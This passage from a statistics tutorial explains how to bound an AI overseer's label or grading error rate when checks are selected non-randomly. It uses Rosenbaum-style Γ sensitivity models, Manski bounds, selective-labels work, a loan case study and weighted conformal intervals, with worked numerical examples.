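The true error rate could equal the 13 percent bound. Suppose checkers check 100 of the 1,300 wrong labels (7.7 percent) and 1,900 of the 8,700 right ones (21.8 percent). For wrong labels, the odds of a check are then a third of the average, and for right ones they are 1.12 times the average. The model allows both at Γ = 3, and the resulting log is exactly the one the developer has. The bound is therefore sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same log can lower it without a further assumption.

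Suppose the developer will train on the labels only if at most 10 percent of all 10,000 are wrong. The highest possible error rate is 0.2 × 5 percent for the checked labels plus 0.8 × 5 percent × Γ for the others, which reaches 10 percent at Γ = 2.25. For any larger Γ, the developer can no longer conclude that the labels are good enough.

### Averaging over the recorded features

These bounds hold among items with the same features, so the developer has to compute them for each group and then average, weighting by group size. In the earlier example, 2 percent of the checked short answers and 14 percent of the checked long ones had wrong labels. At Γ = 3, up to 6 percent of the 3,500 unchecked short answers and 42 percent of the 4,500 unchecked long ones have wrong labels, for a total of at most 2,100 errors, or 26.25 percent. Tripling the raw 5 percent would have given 15 percent, which is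 far too low because it ignores the fact, recorded in the log, that short answers were checked more often than long ones.

Good features can also narrow the range. Suppose the check rate is 20 percent throughout and the overseer's stated confidence splits the labels into two groups. The confident group has 90 percent of the labels and an error rate of 1 percent among the checks, while the doubtful group has the other 10 percent and an error rate of 41 percent. The average is still 5 percent. But at Γ = 3, at most 80.3 percent of the unchecked doubtful labels can be wrong, which is less than three times 41 percent (123 percent), so the bound for all unchecked labels falls from 15 to 10.7 percent.

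### When suspicion triggers the checks

If people check the labels that look doubtful, the error rate among the checked labels is too high an estimate. In the most favourable case at Γ = 3, about 233 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and checkers catch 42.9 percent of them, which leaves an error rate of 1.7 percent among the unchecked labels.

A developer who is sure that wrong labels are at least as likely to be checked as right ones can set the upper limit on λ for wrong labels to 1. The unchecked error rate then lies between 1.7 and 5 percent. The upper end no longer depends on Γ, so it stays at 5 percent however strongly suspicion influences which labels are checked.

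To show that the error rate among unchecked labels is below 5 percent, the developer has to assume that hidden selection has at least a certain strength. Γ is not enough because it only limits how strong selection may be, and zero selection is always within that limit. For example, if wrong labels are at most half as common among the unchecked items as among the checked ones, the unchecked error rate is at most 2.5 percent and the overall rate at most 3 percent. This assumption needs its own evidence, such as a record of how often the escalation rule fired on labels that turned out to be wrong.

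### Between no assumption and a full model

The range in the last row of the table requires no assumption about selection. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) restates Charles Manski's result for an average rating when some ratings are missing. The average is lowest if every missing rating is the bottom score and highest if every one is the top score, so the width of the range is the missing share times the length of the scale. Here the range runs from 1 to 81 percent, a width of 80 percentage points, and adding more items at the same check rate would not narrow it.

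Such bounds are useful when little data is missing. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) computes them for the logs of an AI pipeline in which 448 of 8,843 recorded durations are blank. Of the known durations, 94.5 percent are 30 seconds or less, so the share among all durations, including the blank ones, must lie between 89.7 and 94.8 percent. A developer would have to check about 95 percent of the labels to get a range that narrow for the error rate.

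Chen and colleagues narrow the range with a language model's reading of each customer's conversation. They assume that among customers with the same true rating and recorded features, the model's reading is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. In experiments on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, adding the model's reading made the intervals about 89 percent narrower. A second model's verdict on each label might similarly narrow the range for an overseer's error rate, but not if the developer also uses that verdict to decide which labels to check.

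At the other extreme, an analyst can write down a complete formula for selection and estimate it. To, Adimari and Chiogna (2019), in *Improving estimation of the volume under the ROC surface*, do this for diagnostic tests, with coefficients for how strongly a patient's disease affects the decision to verify it. They report that an earlier version of their method works only for particular formulas, that those formulas can't be checked against the data, and that the estimates of the crucial coefficients are typically far off even in large samples. Their improved version still depends on formulas, and it also requires a recorded feature that has no direct influence on verification.

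### Limiting the outcomes directly

Economists and machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the problem to verification bias in medicine. Some recent work, such as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), still assumes that recorded features explain the selection.

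Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, drop that assumption. They define a confounding function, which for an overseer is the gap between the two error rates at the same features:

δ(x) = u(x) − m(x).

The error rate of all items with features x is then m(x) + (1 − e(x)) · δ(x), and everything except δ can be estimated. The user supplies a lower and an upper limit for δ at each x. Setting both to zero assumes no hidden selection, while setting them to −m(x) and 1 − m(x) assumes nothing. One proposed choice between these extremes is to make the limits proportional to the observed rate, so that u(x) lies between Γ₁m(x) and Γ₂m(x) for user-chosen Γ₁ and Γ₂. The user can also derive limits from substitute outcomes or from the random assignment of cases to decision-makers.

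Rambachan and colleagues prefer limits on outcomes because they doubt that anyone can reason well about past selection decisions, which often involve several people. For example, a bank decides whether to offer a loan, and then the applicant, who may have a better offer from another bank, decides whether to accept. It is hard to say how much unrecorded information shifted the odds of that whole sequence. It is easier to say that rejected applicants would default at most twice as often as similar accepted ones, and lenders already make rough adjustments of this kind.

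Despite this objection, the two approaches are closely related. An appendix to the paper derives the same limits, m/Γ and Γm, from the marginal sensitivity model. The derivation uses only the ratio for the outcome of interest, here a wrong label, so the upper limit can exceed 100 percent. Adding the ratio for right labels caps the upper limit. When m is at most 1/(Γ + 1), the cap has no effect, and the two assumptions are equivalent.

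For a fairly accurate overseer, then, the choice depends only on which question the developer can answer better. Asking how much less likely a wrong label is to be checked works well when the developer wrote the pipeline's escalation rules. When checks depend on users' complaints or on who happened to publish an answer key, it seems better to ask how much worse the unchecked labels could be. The answer to this second question is also easier to test, because checking a small random sample of the unchecked labels would measure the ratio u/m.

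A third version, from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), assumes that among cases with the same features, the odds of an outcome differ between hidden and observed cases by at most a factor Γ. For right-or-wrong labels this is Rosenbaum's model, because the odds ratio is the same whether one compares the odds of error or the odds of being checked. The upper limit becomes Γm / (1 − m + Γm). In the running case, this is 13.6 percent instead of 15 percent at Γ = 3, and 34.5 percent instead of 50 percent at Γ = 10. Reports of Γ should therefore state which ratio it limits.

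### Estimating the bounds

With two groups of answers, the developer can simply count. With dozens of features, someone has to fit models for m(x) and e(x), and errors in these models carry over to the bounds. Rambachan and colleagues reduce the damage by splitting the data into several parts, fitting both models without the part under evaluation, and then giving each item in that part a score. For the upper limit Γm on the unchecked error rate, the average of these scores over all items estimates the highest possible overall error rate:

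- An unchecked item scores Γm(x).
- A checked item scores 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right, plus a correction of Γ · (1 − e(x))/e(x) times the difference between that 1 or 0 and m(x).

For a long answer with m(x) = 14 percent and e(x) = 10 percent, Γ = 3 gives a score of 0.42 if the label is unchecked, 24.22 if it is checked and wrong, and −3.78 if it is checked and right. If the 14 percent is correct, the corrections average zero. If the model underestimates the error rate, checkers find more errors than it predicts, and the large positive scores offset the underestimate. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the two models, so it stays small if either model is accurate.

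Some quantities are harder to bound because the unknown errors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 checked labels have low stated confidence, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors found. At a uniform check rate, the weighted estimate is that 60 percent of all errors have low confidence. With Γ = 3, the unchecked labels may hold anywhere from 80 to 720 errors with low confidence and from 53 to 480 without it. The lowest possible share combines 80 with 480, and the highest combines 720 with 53. Including the errors already found, the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. For many features, Rambachan and colleagues find these combinations with linear programming. In their simulations, with 500 to 2,500 cases, the estimated limits were within 0.004 of the correct ones on average.

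### The Australian loan study

Rambachan and colleagues apply the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0 percent of those loans defaulted within five months. They assume that applicants without a loan would have defaulted at least as often as similar applicants with one, and at most Γ times as often.

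Allowing for hidden selection can change which applicants look riskiest. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, an ordinary credit score and one based on the highest possible default rate at Γ = 2 would lead to different decisions on 10.1 percent of applications. This is partly because the worst-case rate rises most for applicants who rarely get a loan. The ranking of label types can change in the same way. At Γ = 2, a type with a 4 percent error rate among checked labels and a 90 percent check rate has a worst-case error rate of 4.4 percent, while a type with a 3 percent error rate among checked labels and a 10 percent check rate has a worst-case rate of 5.7 percent. This reversal doesn't occur among labels already known to be unchecked, because Γ = 2 doubles both rates.

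The paper also evaluates an existing type of score by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The error is 0.143 with no hidden selection and between 0.138 and 0.182 at Γ = 2. For loans that default 2 percent of the time, always predicting 2 percent would give an error of about 0.02, so the change in error is more informative than its level. The error is 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others. This difference remains until Γ reaches 1.69, so dismissing it would require arguing that applicants without a loan are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants who got one.

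The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, is much less stable. It is 0.637 without hidden selection, but could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 at Γ = 1.5, a range that includes both a weak score and a fairly useful one. Conclusions drawn from the same log can therefore be much more robust for one measure of an overseer's quality than for another.

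### Adding sampling error

So far, we have treated the 5 percent as exact, but a somewhat higher rate could also produce 100 errors in 2,000 checks. The standard exact method gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 5.9 percent for m. Using that limit instead of 5 percent, at Γ = 3, raises the limit for the unchecked labels from 15 to 17.6 percent and the overall limit from 13 to 15.1 percent. The breaking point for the 10 percent rule falls from Γ = 2.25 to Γ = 1.9.

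With ten times as many items and checks, the confidence limit on m would be 5.3 percent and the limit for the unchecked labels would be 15.8 percent. No number of checks of the same kind would bring the second limit below 15 percent. Mansouri's simulations at Γ = 2 show the same pattern. As the number of cases grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the average width of the intervals, including sampling error, fell from 0.614 to 0.147, while the width due to hidden selection alone stayed at 0.095.

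If checkers find no errors in 100 labels from a group, the estimate of m is zero, and so is Γ times m for any finite Γ. The method would then certify all the group's unchecked labels as correct. Using the upper confidence limit for m, 2.95 percent, avoids this and bounds the error rate of the unchecked labels at 8.9 percent when Γ = 3. A developer who does this for several groups has to divide the 5 percent chance that a limit is too low among them, which raises each limit a little.

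A test on real outcomes suggests that leaving out sampling error is a serious mistake. Mansouri took 53,367 loans with known repayment and, in each of 20 trials, hid about 55 percent of the outcomes in a way that depended on the outcomes, with a true Γ of 3. The target was a model's average loss on its worst 5 or 10 percent of predictions. Intervals computed with the correct Γ but no allowance for sampling error contained the true value in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and the target. Intervals widened for sampling error contained it in 19 or 20. The unwidened intervals never contained the true value at any tested Γ below 2.

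### Comparing two overseers

A developer choosing between two overseers only needs to know which has the lower error rate. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that bounding two policies' performance separately and subtracting the results gives an unnecessarily wide range. Cases that both policies treat alike add the same uncertainty to both, and it cancels in the difference.

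Some comparisons hold without assuming any limit on selection. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study whether an existing algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without becoming less fair. They fill in every missing outcome so that the existing algorithm is right about it. If a rival is still more accurate, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

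Neither paper is about overseers, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose overseers A and B label the same 10,000 answers as correct or incorrect and disagree on 150. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 150 affect which of them has fewer errors. If checks cover 120 of these and B is right on 100, B has fewer errors even if A is right on all 30 others. If checks cover only 30 and B is right on 25, we can't tell from the log alone who has fewer errors, because A could be right on the other 120. B's error rate on the checked disagreements is 16.7 percent, and B has fewer errors overall as long as its rate on the unchecked ones is below 58.3 percent. If the 150 items have the same recorded features, that holds for any Γ below 3.5. Allowing for sampling error in only 30 checks lowers that limit to about 1.8.

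## Computing an interval that allows for hidden selection

In the grade version of the running case, ordinary split conformal prediction put an interval of plus or minus 12 points around each unchecked grade, because 10 percent of the checked grades were off by more than that. The limit on error rates also applies to errors of this size, so at Γ = 3, up to 30 percent of the unchecked grades could be off by more than 12 points. Intervals meant to cover 90 percent of them might therefore cover only 70 percent.

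Jin et al. and Yin et al. use their bounds on the weights in equivalent algorithms, which widen the interval until it reaches the target coverage under every selection process within Γ.

### The procedure

1. Split the log into two parts. On the first part, fit the predictor and a model of the check rate e(x). The overseer's grade can serve as the prediction without any fitting, so often only the check rate needs a model.
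2. Compute the nonconformity score S of every checked item in the second part, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the lowest and highest weight that Γ allows for each of these items and for the new item. For a check rate of 20 percent and Γ = 3, these are 2⅓ and 13 if the new item could be any of the 10,000.
4. Go up the sorted list. At each score, give that score and all smaller ones their lowest weight, and give all larger ones their highest. The new item also gets its highest weight, with a score of infinity. Work out what share of the total weight lies at or below the current score.
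5. Stop at the first score where this share reaches 1 − α. That score is the interval's half-width.

If ℓᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest weights of the item with the i-th smallest score, and the new item is number n + 1, the share at the k-th score is

F(k) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ) / (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ + uₖ₊₁ + … + uₙ + uₙ₊₁).

Each step up the list changes one item's weight from high to low and moves it into the numerator, so F(k) can only rise. One pass through the list is therefore enough. At Γ = 1 the two weights are equal, and the procedure is ordinary weighted conformal prediction.

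The nine checks from the earlier example had scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 14, and the 80 percent interval was plus or minus 9. With a uniform check rate of 20 percent and Γ = 1.5, the lowest weight is 3⅔ and the highest is 7. At the score of 9, the eight items up to that score get the lowest weight and add up to 29⅓. The score of 14 and the new item get the highest weight and add 14, so the eight items' share of the total weight is 68 percent. At the score of 14, the share is 33 out of 40, or 82.5 percent, so the half-width becomes 14. At Γ = 2, the weights are 3 and 9, and the share at the last score is 27 out of 36, or 75 percent. No score reaches 80 percent, so the only valid interval is the whole scale from 0 to 100.

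The procedure works with any score and any predictor. Both papers also use a score based on quantile regression, which estimates a lower and an upper limit for the truth from an item's features. S is then the distance by which the truth falls outside these limits, and it is negative if the truth falls inside. The final interval extends both limits by the cut-off, so items that look harder get longer intervals. If hidden selection distorts the fitted limits, the intervals may be longer than necessary, but they don't lose coverage.

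### Why this assignment of weights is the worst case

The developer knows a range for each weight and wants the longest interval that any weights in those ranges could produce. The interval is longest when small scores carry as little of the total weight as possible, because the running total of the weights then reaches 1 − α at the largest possible score.

Let A be the total weight of the k smallest scores and B the weight of everything else, including the new item. The share of weight at or below the k-th score is A / (A + B). Jin and colleagues point out that this fraction rises with A and falls with B. No item belongs to both groups, so we can minimise A and maximise B separately, and the minimum of the fraction is exactly F(k). With 1,999 checks there are 2¹⁹⁹⁹ ways to give each item its lowest or highest weight, but only those that switch once from low to high as the scores increase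 can be the worst case.

The true share is therefore at least F(k) at every score. It reaches 1 − α no later than F(k) does, so the procedure's cut-off is never smaller than the one the true weights would give. If we knew only the ranges, no smaller cut-off would be safe, because the true weights could be the lowest allowed for all scores below the chosen one and the highest allowed for the chosen score and everything above it. The scores below would then hold less than 1 − α of the weight, and ordinary weighted conformal prediction would pick the same cut-off.

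Yin and colleagues work through the list in the opposite direction, from the largest score down. They start with every weight at its lowest value, then raise the weights one at a time, beginning with the new item and the largest score, until the raised weights make up a share α of the total. The two versions pick the same score unless a share equals α exactly, in which case Yin's rule picks the next larger score.

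For an overseer, the worst case is a pipeline that checks items with small errors as often as Γ allows and items with large errors as rarely as Γ allows. Each checked item with a large error then represents many unchecked ones. Answer keys that exist mainly for easy questions produce a similar pattern, though probably without such a sharp switch at one score. Jin, Ren and Candès, in *Supplementary Information for Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*, also consider it unlikely that real selection would put every odds ratio at one of the two extremes. They sketch a variant that gets shorter intervals by assuming a logistic formula for selection, which the data cannot confirm.

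### Why the interval is valid for every allowed pattern

If we knew the true weights, weighted conformal prediction would keep its coverage guarantee even under hidden selection. This is because if we mixed the new item in with the checked ones and forgot which was which, the probability that any given item was the new one would be proportional to its weight.

Nobody knows the real pattern, but we assume Γ allows it. Yin and colleagues take the union of the intervals for all the patterns Γ allows. This union includes the interval for the real pattern, so it contains the truth at least as often as that interval does. In the grading case, all the intervals are centred on the overseer's grade, so the union is the longest of them.

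This argument doesn't need a correction for the number of patterns, even though there are infinitely many. An analyst who tries many analyses and reports the most favourable one needs such a correction, but here the developer keeps all of them. It also doesn't matter that the worst pattern may differ between sets of checks.

The bounds on the weights depend only on x, so the developer also doesn't have to recompute the cut-off for every possible true grade of the new item.

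The union includes some patterns that no real population could follow, because the procedure ignores the requirement that the ratio λ average 1 over checked items with the same features. Its intervals are therefore often longer than the assumption alone justifies. Yin and colleagues remove some of the excess length by adding constraints on the weights.

### The cut-off in the grading case

Suppose people check 1,999 grades, one fewer than before so that the ranks are round numbers. The check rate is 20 percent for every item, and the target is 90 percent coverage. At Γ = 1, all weights are equal, so the share at the k-th score is k/2,000. It reaches 90 percent at the 1,800th score.

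At Γ = 3, the 1,960 smallest scores have a combined weight of 1,960 × 2⅓ ≈ 4,573, and the other 39 scores and the new item have a combined weight of 40 × 13 = 520. The smallest scores therefore have 89.8 percent of the total weight. Including the 1,961st score raises their share to 90.02 percent, so that score is the cut-off. Only 38 of the checked grades have larger errors, compared with 199 at Γ = 1. Since 100 of the checked grades are off by more than 20 points, the half-width is more than 20 points instead of about 12.

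This interval applies to a grade drawn from the whole set. For a grade known to be unchecked, the weights are 1⅓ and 12, and the cut-off is the 1,976th score.

| Γ | Cut-off, any item | Ordinary target with the same cut-off | Cut-off, unchecked items | Ordinary target with the same cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800th | 90% | 1,800th | 90% |
| 1.5 | 1,890th | 94.5% | 1,906th | 95.3% |
| 2 | 1,929th | 96.4% | 1,946th | 97.3% |
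| 3 | 1,961st | 98.0% | 1,976th | 98.8% |
| 5 | 1,982nd | 99.1% | 1,992nd | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1,993rd | 99.6% | 1,998th | 99.9% |

At a constant check rate, a shortcut gives these ranks without going through the list. The papers don't state it, but it follows from their formula. If all items have the same lowest weight ℓ and the same highest weight u, only the ratio ρ = u/ℓ matters, and the condition for stopping is

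k / (k + (n + 1 − k)ρ) ≥ 1 − α.

Solving for k gives

k ≥ (n + 1) · (1 − α)ρ / (α + (1 − α)ρ).

Ordinary split conformal prediction stops at the first k that is at least (n + 1)(1 − α′), where α′ is its permitted rate of misses. The two conditions are the same if

α′ = α / (α + (1 − α)ρ).

When the check rate is constant, allowing for hidden selection amounts to running the ordinary method with a stricter target, which divides the odds of a miss, α/(1 − α), by ρ. For unchecked items, ρ is Γ² whatever the check rate, so at Γ = 3 a target of one miss for every 9 hits becomes one for every 81. For the whole set, at the same Γ and a 20 percent check rate, ρ is 13 / 2⅓ = 5.57, and α′ is 1.96 percent. If people checked half of all items, ρ would be 3, because more of each checked item's weight would represent the item itself.

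Under the stricter target, the interval for unchecked items at Γ = 3 leaves out 1.2 percent of the checked grades. Errors that large can be at most three times as common among the unchecked grades as among the checked ones, so the interval misses at most 3.7 percent of the unchecked grades, far fewer than the permitted 10 percent.

A strict target makes the result depend on very few scores. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* repeats a common rule that about 1,000 calibration items are usually enough. With 1,000 checks and Γ = 3, the cut-off for unchecked items is the twelfth-largest score, so a handful of unusual errors could change it substantially.

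With too few checks, there is no finite cut-off. Yin and colleagues give the lowest miss rate that a finite interval can achieve, which is the new item's highest weight divided by the sum of that weight and the lowest weights of all the checked items. At a constant check rate, a 90 percent target on unchecked items requires at least 9Γ² checks, so 100 checks are enough up to Γ = 3.3 and 1,999 up to Γ = 14.9.

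When check rates differ, the new item's features affect the limit. Suppose again that in the nine-check example the scores 7, 9 and 14 belong to long answers, which people check 10 percent of the time, and the others to short ones, which they check 30 percent of the time. At Γ = 1.2, a new short answer gets an interval of plus or minus 14. A new long answer has a highest weight of 11.8, and the lowest weights of the nine checked items total 43.2. The new answer's weight is more than a fifth of the combined weight, so its 80 percent interval is the whole scale.

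### The coverage theorem and estimated check rates

Jin and colleagues prove that the interval contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α if the developer knows e(x) and the real selection stays within Γ. This holds for any number of checks, any distribution of grades and any overseer, as long as the items are independent draws. The probability is an average over items and over sets of checks. They also give a separate procedure with a guarantee for the particular set of checks a developer has.

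Check rates are seldom known when selection is hidden. A developer who picks items by lottery knows the rates, but then checking cannot depend on the truth. One exception is a quota that requires checkers to check one in five answers of each type but lets them choose which ones. Counting also gives almost exact rates when there are only a few types and thousands of items. In most other cases, someone has to estimate e(x) with a model.

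The computed bounds, written ℓ̂(x) and û(x), are then not quite right, and the theorem guarantees a coverage of only 1 − α − Δ. Jin and colleagues state Δ in a general form with a choice of norms, the simplest version of which is

Δ = [ E(ℓ̂ − w)₊ + E(w − û)₊ + E(w · (w − û)₊)/n ] / min ℓ̂.

Here w is the true weight, E is an average over checked items, and the subscript + means negative values count as zero. The last term in the brackets comes from the new item and is tiny when n is large.

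The only mistakes that enter this formula are lower bounds above the true weight and upper bounds below it. This follows from the proof, which compares the share of weight computed from the bounds with the share under the true weights. Wherever the true weight lies between its bounds, a mistake in the bounds can only lengthen the interval. If a bound is on the wrong side of the true weight, the computed share may be too high, but by no more than the distance between the two divided by the total weight.

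The true weight usually lies well inside its range, which leaves room for errors in e(x). For example, a long answer with a check rate of 10 percent has a true weight of 10 if there is no hidden selection. At Γ = 3, the computed range contains 10 for any estimated check rate between 3.6 and 25 percent, so even a very poor estimate does not reduce coverage.

Hidden selection leaves less room for error in the estimated check rate. Suppose the developer's model puts the check rate for long answers at one in seven instead of one in ten. At Γ = 3, the computed range of weights is then 3 to 19 instead of 4 to 28. The true weight is 1 + 9λ, which is at most 19 when λ is at most 2. The mistake is harmless if knowing the truth changes the odds of a check by at most a factor of 2, and the rest of the allowance, from 2 to 3, covers the error in the model. An estimate that is too low raises both bounds,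 and the lower bound may then exceed the true weight of items that people check unusually often.

Suppose λ is 2.25 for the 70 long answers that checkers found wrongly graded. Their true weight is then 21.25, which is 2.25 above the upper bound. These answers make up 3.5 percent of the 2,000 checked items, so the average overrun is 0.079. Dividing by the smallest lower bound, 1.78 for short answers, gives Δ = 0.044, and the guarantee falls from 90 to 85.6 percent.

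Yin and colleagues derive a different loss term, which in the notation for checks is

Δ = (Γ/2) · P(R = 1) · E|1/ê(x) − 1/e(x)|.

At Γ = 1, this is the loss that Lei and Candès found for ordinary weighting. It counts every error in the check rate, whether or not a bound passes the true weight, and it grows in proportion to Γ. In the long-answers example it is 22.5 percentage points, and it would be just as large without hidden selection. Both limits are valid, so the smaller one applies. A developer can't compute either for a real log, because they depend on the true weights or the true check rates. They still help show which mistakes matter, and they suggest erring towards a range that is too wide.

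The theorem of Jin and colleagues holds for any bounds, so it also applies when Γ is too small. Suppose the check rate is 20 percent throughout and the developer assumes Γ = 2, but the 5 percent of checked items with the largest errors have λ = 3. For unchecked items, Δ is 10 percentage points, but actual coverage is better. The cut-off at Γ = 2 leaves out 2.7 percent of the checked grades. Errors that large are three times as common among unchecked grades, at 8.1 percent, so the interval still covers about 92 percent of the unchecked grades. The procedure's slack makes up for the mistake here, but a developer who removes the slack to get shorter intervals also loses this protection.

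### Tests on simulated data

Coverage is hard to test on real data because the missing true values are never observed. Both groups therefore simulated data with a known selection process and made that process close to the worst that Γ allows.

Yin and colleagues simulated people with 20 recorded features and a treatment rate between 25 and 50 percent. The noise in the outcomes was constant in one version of the simulation and varied in the other. They fit random forests on 2,250 treated people, calibrated on another 750, and measured coverage on 10,000 new people against a target of 80 percent. Outcomes far from what the features predict were Γ times as common among untreated people as among treated ones, and outcomes near the prediction were 1/Γ times as common. In an overseer's log, this would mean that the overseer rarely checks cases where the truth is far from the prediction.

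| Γ | Corrected, constant noise | Uncorrected, constant noise | Corrected, varying noise | Uncorrected, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 75% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 85% | 69% | 85% | 70% |
| 3 | 87% | 60% | 87% | 64% |
| 4 | 87% | 54% | 89% | 59% |

The uncorrected method is weighted conformal prediction that assumes no hidden selection. Its intervals stay the same length as Γ grows, and at Γ = 4 they miss almost half of the outcomes. The average coverage of the corrected intervals never falls below the target, but it is higher than necessary.

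The shortcut for constant check rates predicts this excess quite well. The average treatment rate in the simulation is about 42 percent. At Γ = 4, this makes ρ about 4.9 and leaves 4.9 percent of treated people's outcomes outside the interval. Untreated people's outcomes fall outside four times as often, or 19.4 percent of the time. The average over both groups is 13.4 percent, so coverage is about 87 percent, the same as in the simulation with constant noise. The excess therefore comes from the procedure and would not disappear with more data.

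Yin and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' method, which gives an interval for the average treatment effect. That interval contained only 3 percent of the individual effects at Γ = 1 and 37 percent at Γ = 4. This low coverage is expected, because individual effects can vary widely even when their average is known precisely. So a developer who has bounded an overseer's average error shouldn't use that bound as an interval around a single grade.

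Jin and colleagues varied more conditions. They did 1,000 runs for each combination of sample size (500, 2,000 or 5,000 items for fitting and the same number for calibration), number of features (4 or 20), Γ (from 1 to 5) and target (from 10 to 90 percent). A hidden signal produced all the variation in outcomes that the features did not explain. People whose signal was extreme in either direction had the lowest treatment rate that Γ allows, and everyone else had the highest.

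The results appear as graphs without exact figures. With the correction, coverage was at or above the target in every setting, but it fell short when the method ignored hidden selection. Using estimated treatment rates instead of the true ones made little difference. The estimated bounds were sometimes far from the correct ones, especially at large Γ, but the loss term Δ was often very close to zero. This would be expected if most errors stay within the gap between a bound and the true weight.

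Coverage came closest to the target when the target was near 50 percent, because the procedure's worst-case weights then nearly matched the real ones, leaving little slack. In this simulation, the outcomes with the highest weight make up a share 1/(Γ + 1) of those observed, which is just enough for λ to average 1. Treatment rates ranged from about 30 to 54 percent, and at those rates a target near 50 percent puts the cut-off at about the point where the real weights switch from low to high. At a target of 90 percent, the cut-off is much further out, so the procedure gives low weights to many items whose real weight is high.

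In all these simulations, the method received the same Γ that generated the data. The tests therefore confirm that the mathematics and the code work when the assumption is true, and that ignoring hidden selection can make the intervals unreliable. They do not show which values of Γ occur in practice.

Jin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, based on a study of whether a programme about mindset improves students' school results. They kept the students' real features and a treatment rate fitted to the real data, but simulated the outcomes and the hidden selection, with Γ between 1.5 and 5. They had about 1,900 students for calibration, nearly as many as the checks in the grading case, and 2,500 for testing. Average coverage over 1,000 repetitions was always at or slightly above the target, while intervals that ignored the hidden selection again covered too few outcomes.

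## How wide the intervals get and how to tighten them

Allowing for hidden selection widens the intervals by an amount that depends on the largest checked errors. Suppose the checked grading errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 4.6 percent of them then exceed 20 points, close to the 5 percent in the running case. With no hidden selection, the 90 percent half-width is 16.4 points, which replaces the 12 points used so far. At Γ = 3 and a 20 percent check rate, the procedure that searches for the least favourable weights leaves out only the largest 1.96 percent of checked errors, so the half-width grows to 23.3 points.

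### The cost in points and in checks

Each cell below gives the half-width in points for a log with many checks and, in brackets, the smallest number of checks that produces a finite 90 percent interval. All items in a column have the same check rate.

| Γ | Any item, check rate 10% | Any item, check rate 20% | Any item, check rate 50% | Unchecked items, any check rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 (9) | 16.4 (9) | 16.4 (9) | 16.4 (9) |
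| 1.5 | 19.5 (19) | 19.2 (18) | 18.2 (14) | 19.9 (21) |
| 2 | 21.6 (32) | 21.0 (27) | 19.4 (18) | 22.1 (36) |
| 3 | 24.2 (63) | 23.3 (51) | 21.0 (27) | 25.1 (81) |
| 5 | 27.1 (148) | 26.0 (105) | 22.9 (45) | 28.5 (225) |
| 10 | 30.5 (432) | 29.0 (264) | 25.4 (90) | 32.6 (900) |

The widths grow slowly because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. If the errors instead follow a double exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the half-width starts at about the same value, 16.3 points, but reaches 27.8 at Γ = 3 and a 20 percent check rate.

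A log with barely the minimum number of checks is of little use. With 51 checks at Γ = 3, the half-width is the largest checked error. For normal errors, its median is about 25 points, but in one log out of five it falls below 20 or above 31. Raising the target from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the minimum by 11, so a 99 percent interval for unchecked items at Γ = 3 requires 891 checks.

Even a large log can give an infinite interval for a kind of answer that people rarely check. On a scale from 0 to 100, that interval covers the whole scale. Suppose a log has 2,000 checks, nearly all on answers with a check rate of 20 percent. At Γ = 3, a new answer gets an infinite interval if its check rate is below about 0.6 percent, because its highest possible weight then exceeds a tenth of the total. Without hidden selection, the cutoff would be 0.09 percent.

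### Weights that cannot all be true

Much of the extra width comes from the procedure rather than the assumption about selection. In the running case there are 10,000 answers, and each weight is the number of answers that a checked one represents, so the weights should add up to about 10,000. At Γ = 3, the least favourable weights (2⅓ up to the cut-off and 13 beyond it) add up to only about 5,080.

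The 39 items beyond the cut-off, including the new one, represent 507 answers, which is 10 percent of 5,080 but only 5 percent of 10,000. So even under the worst selection that Γ = 3 allows, an interval of plus or minus 23.3 points covers about 95 percent of all answers, above the target of 90 percent.

If we fix the total at 10,000 answers, a 90 percent interval may miss 1,000 of them. Each checked answer beyond the cut-off represents at most 13 answers, so about 77 of the 2,000 checked answers can lie beyond it. That is 3.8 percent instead of 2.0 percent, and the half-width falls to 20.7 points.

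This difference can be large for an overseer that is usually close but sometimes misreads an answer completely. If 3 percent of its checked grades are off by 50 points or more, a cut-off that leaves out the largest 2.0 percent of errors gives a half-width above 50 points, while one that leaves out 3.8 percent gives a half-width within the range of its ordinary errors.

### A guarantee for the log in hand

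Jin and colleagues give a second procedure that uses the known total for any mix of check rates. It has what they call a PAC-type ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that, with probability 1 − δ, the set of checks in the log yields an interval with coverage of at least 1 − α. The earlier procedure, which they call marginal, guarantees coverage only on average over sets of checks.

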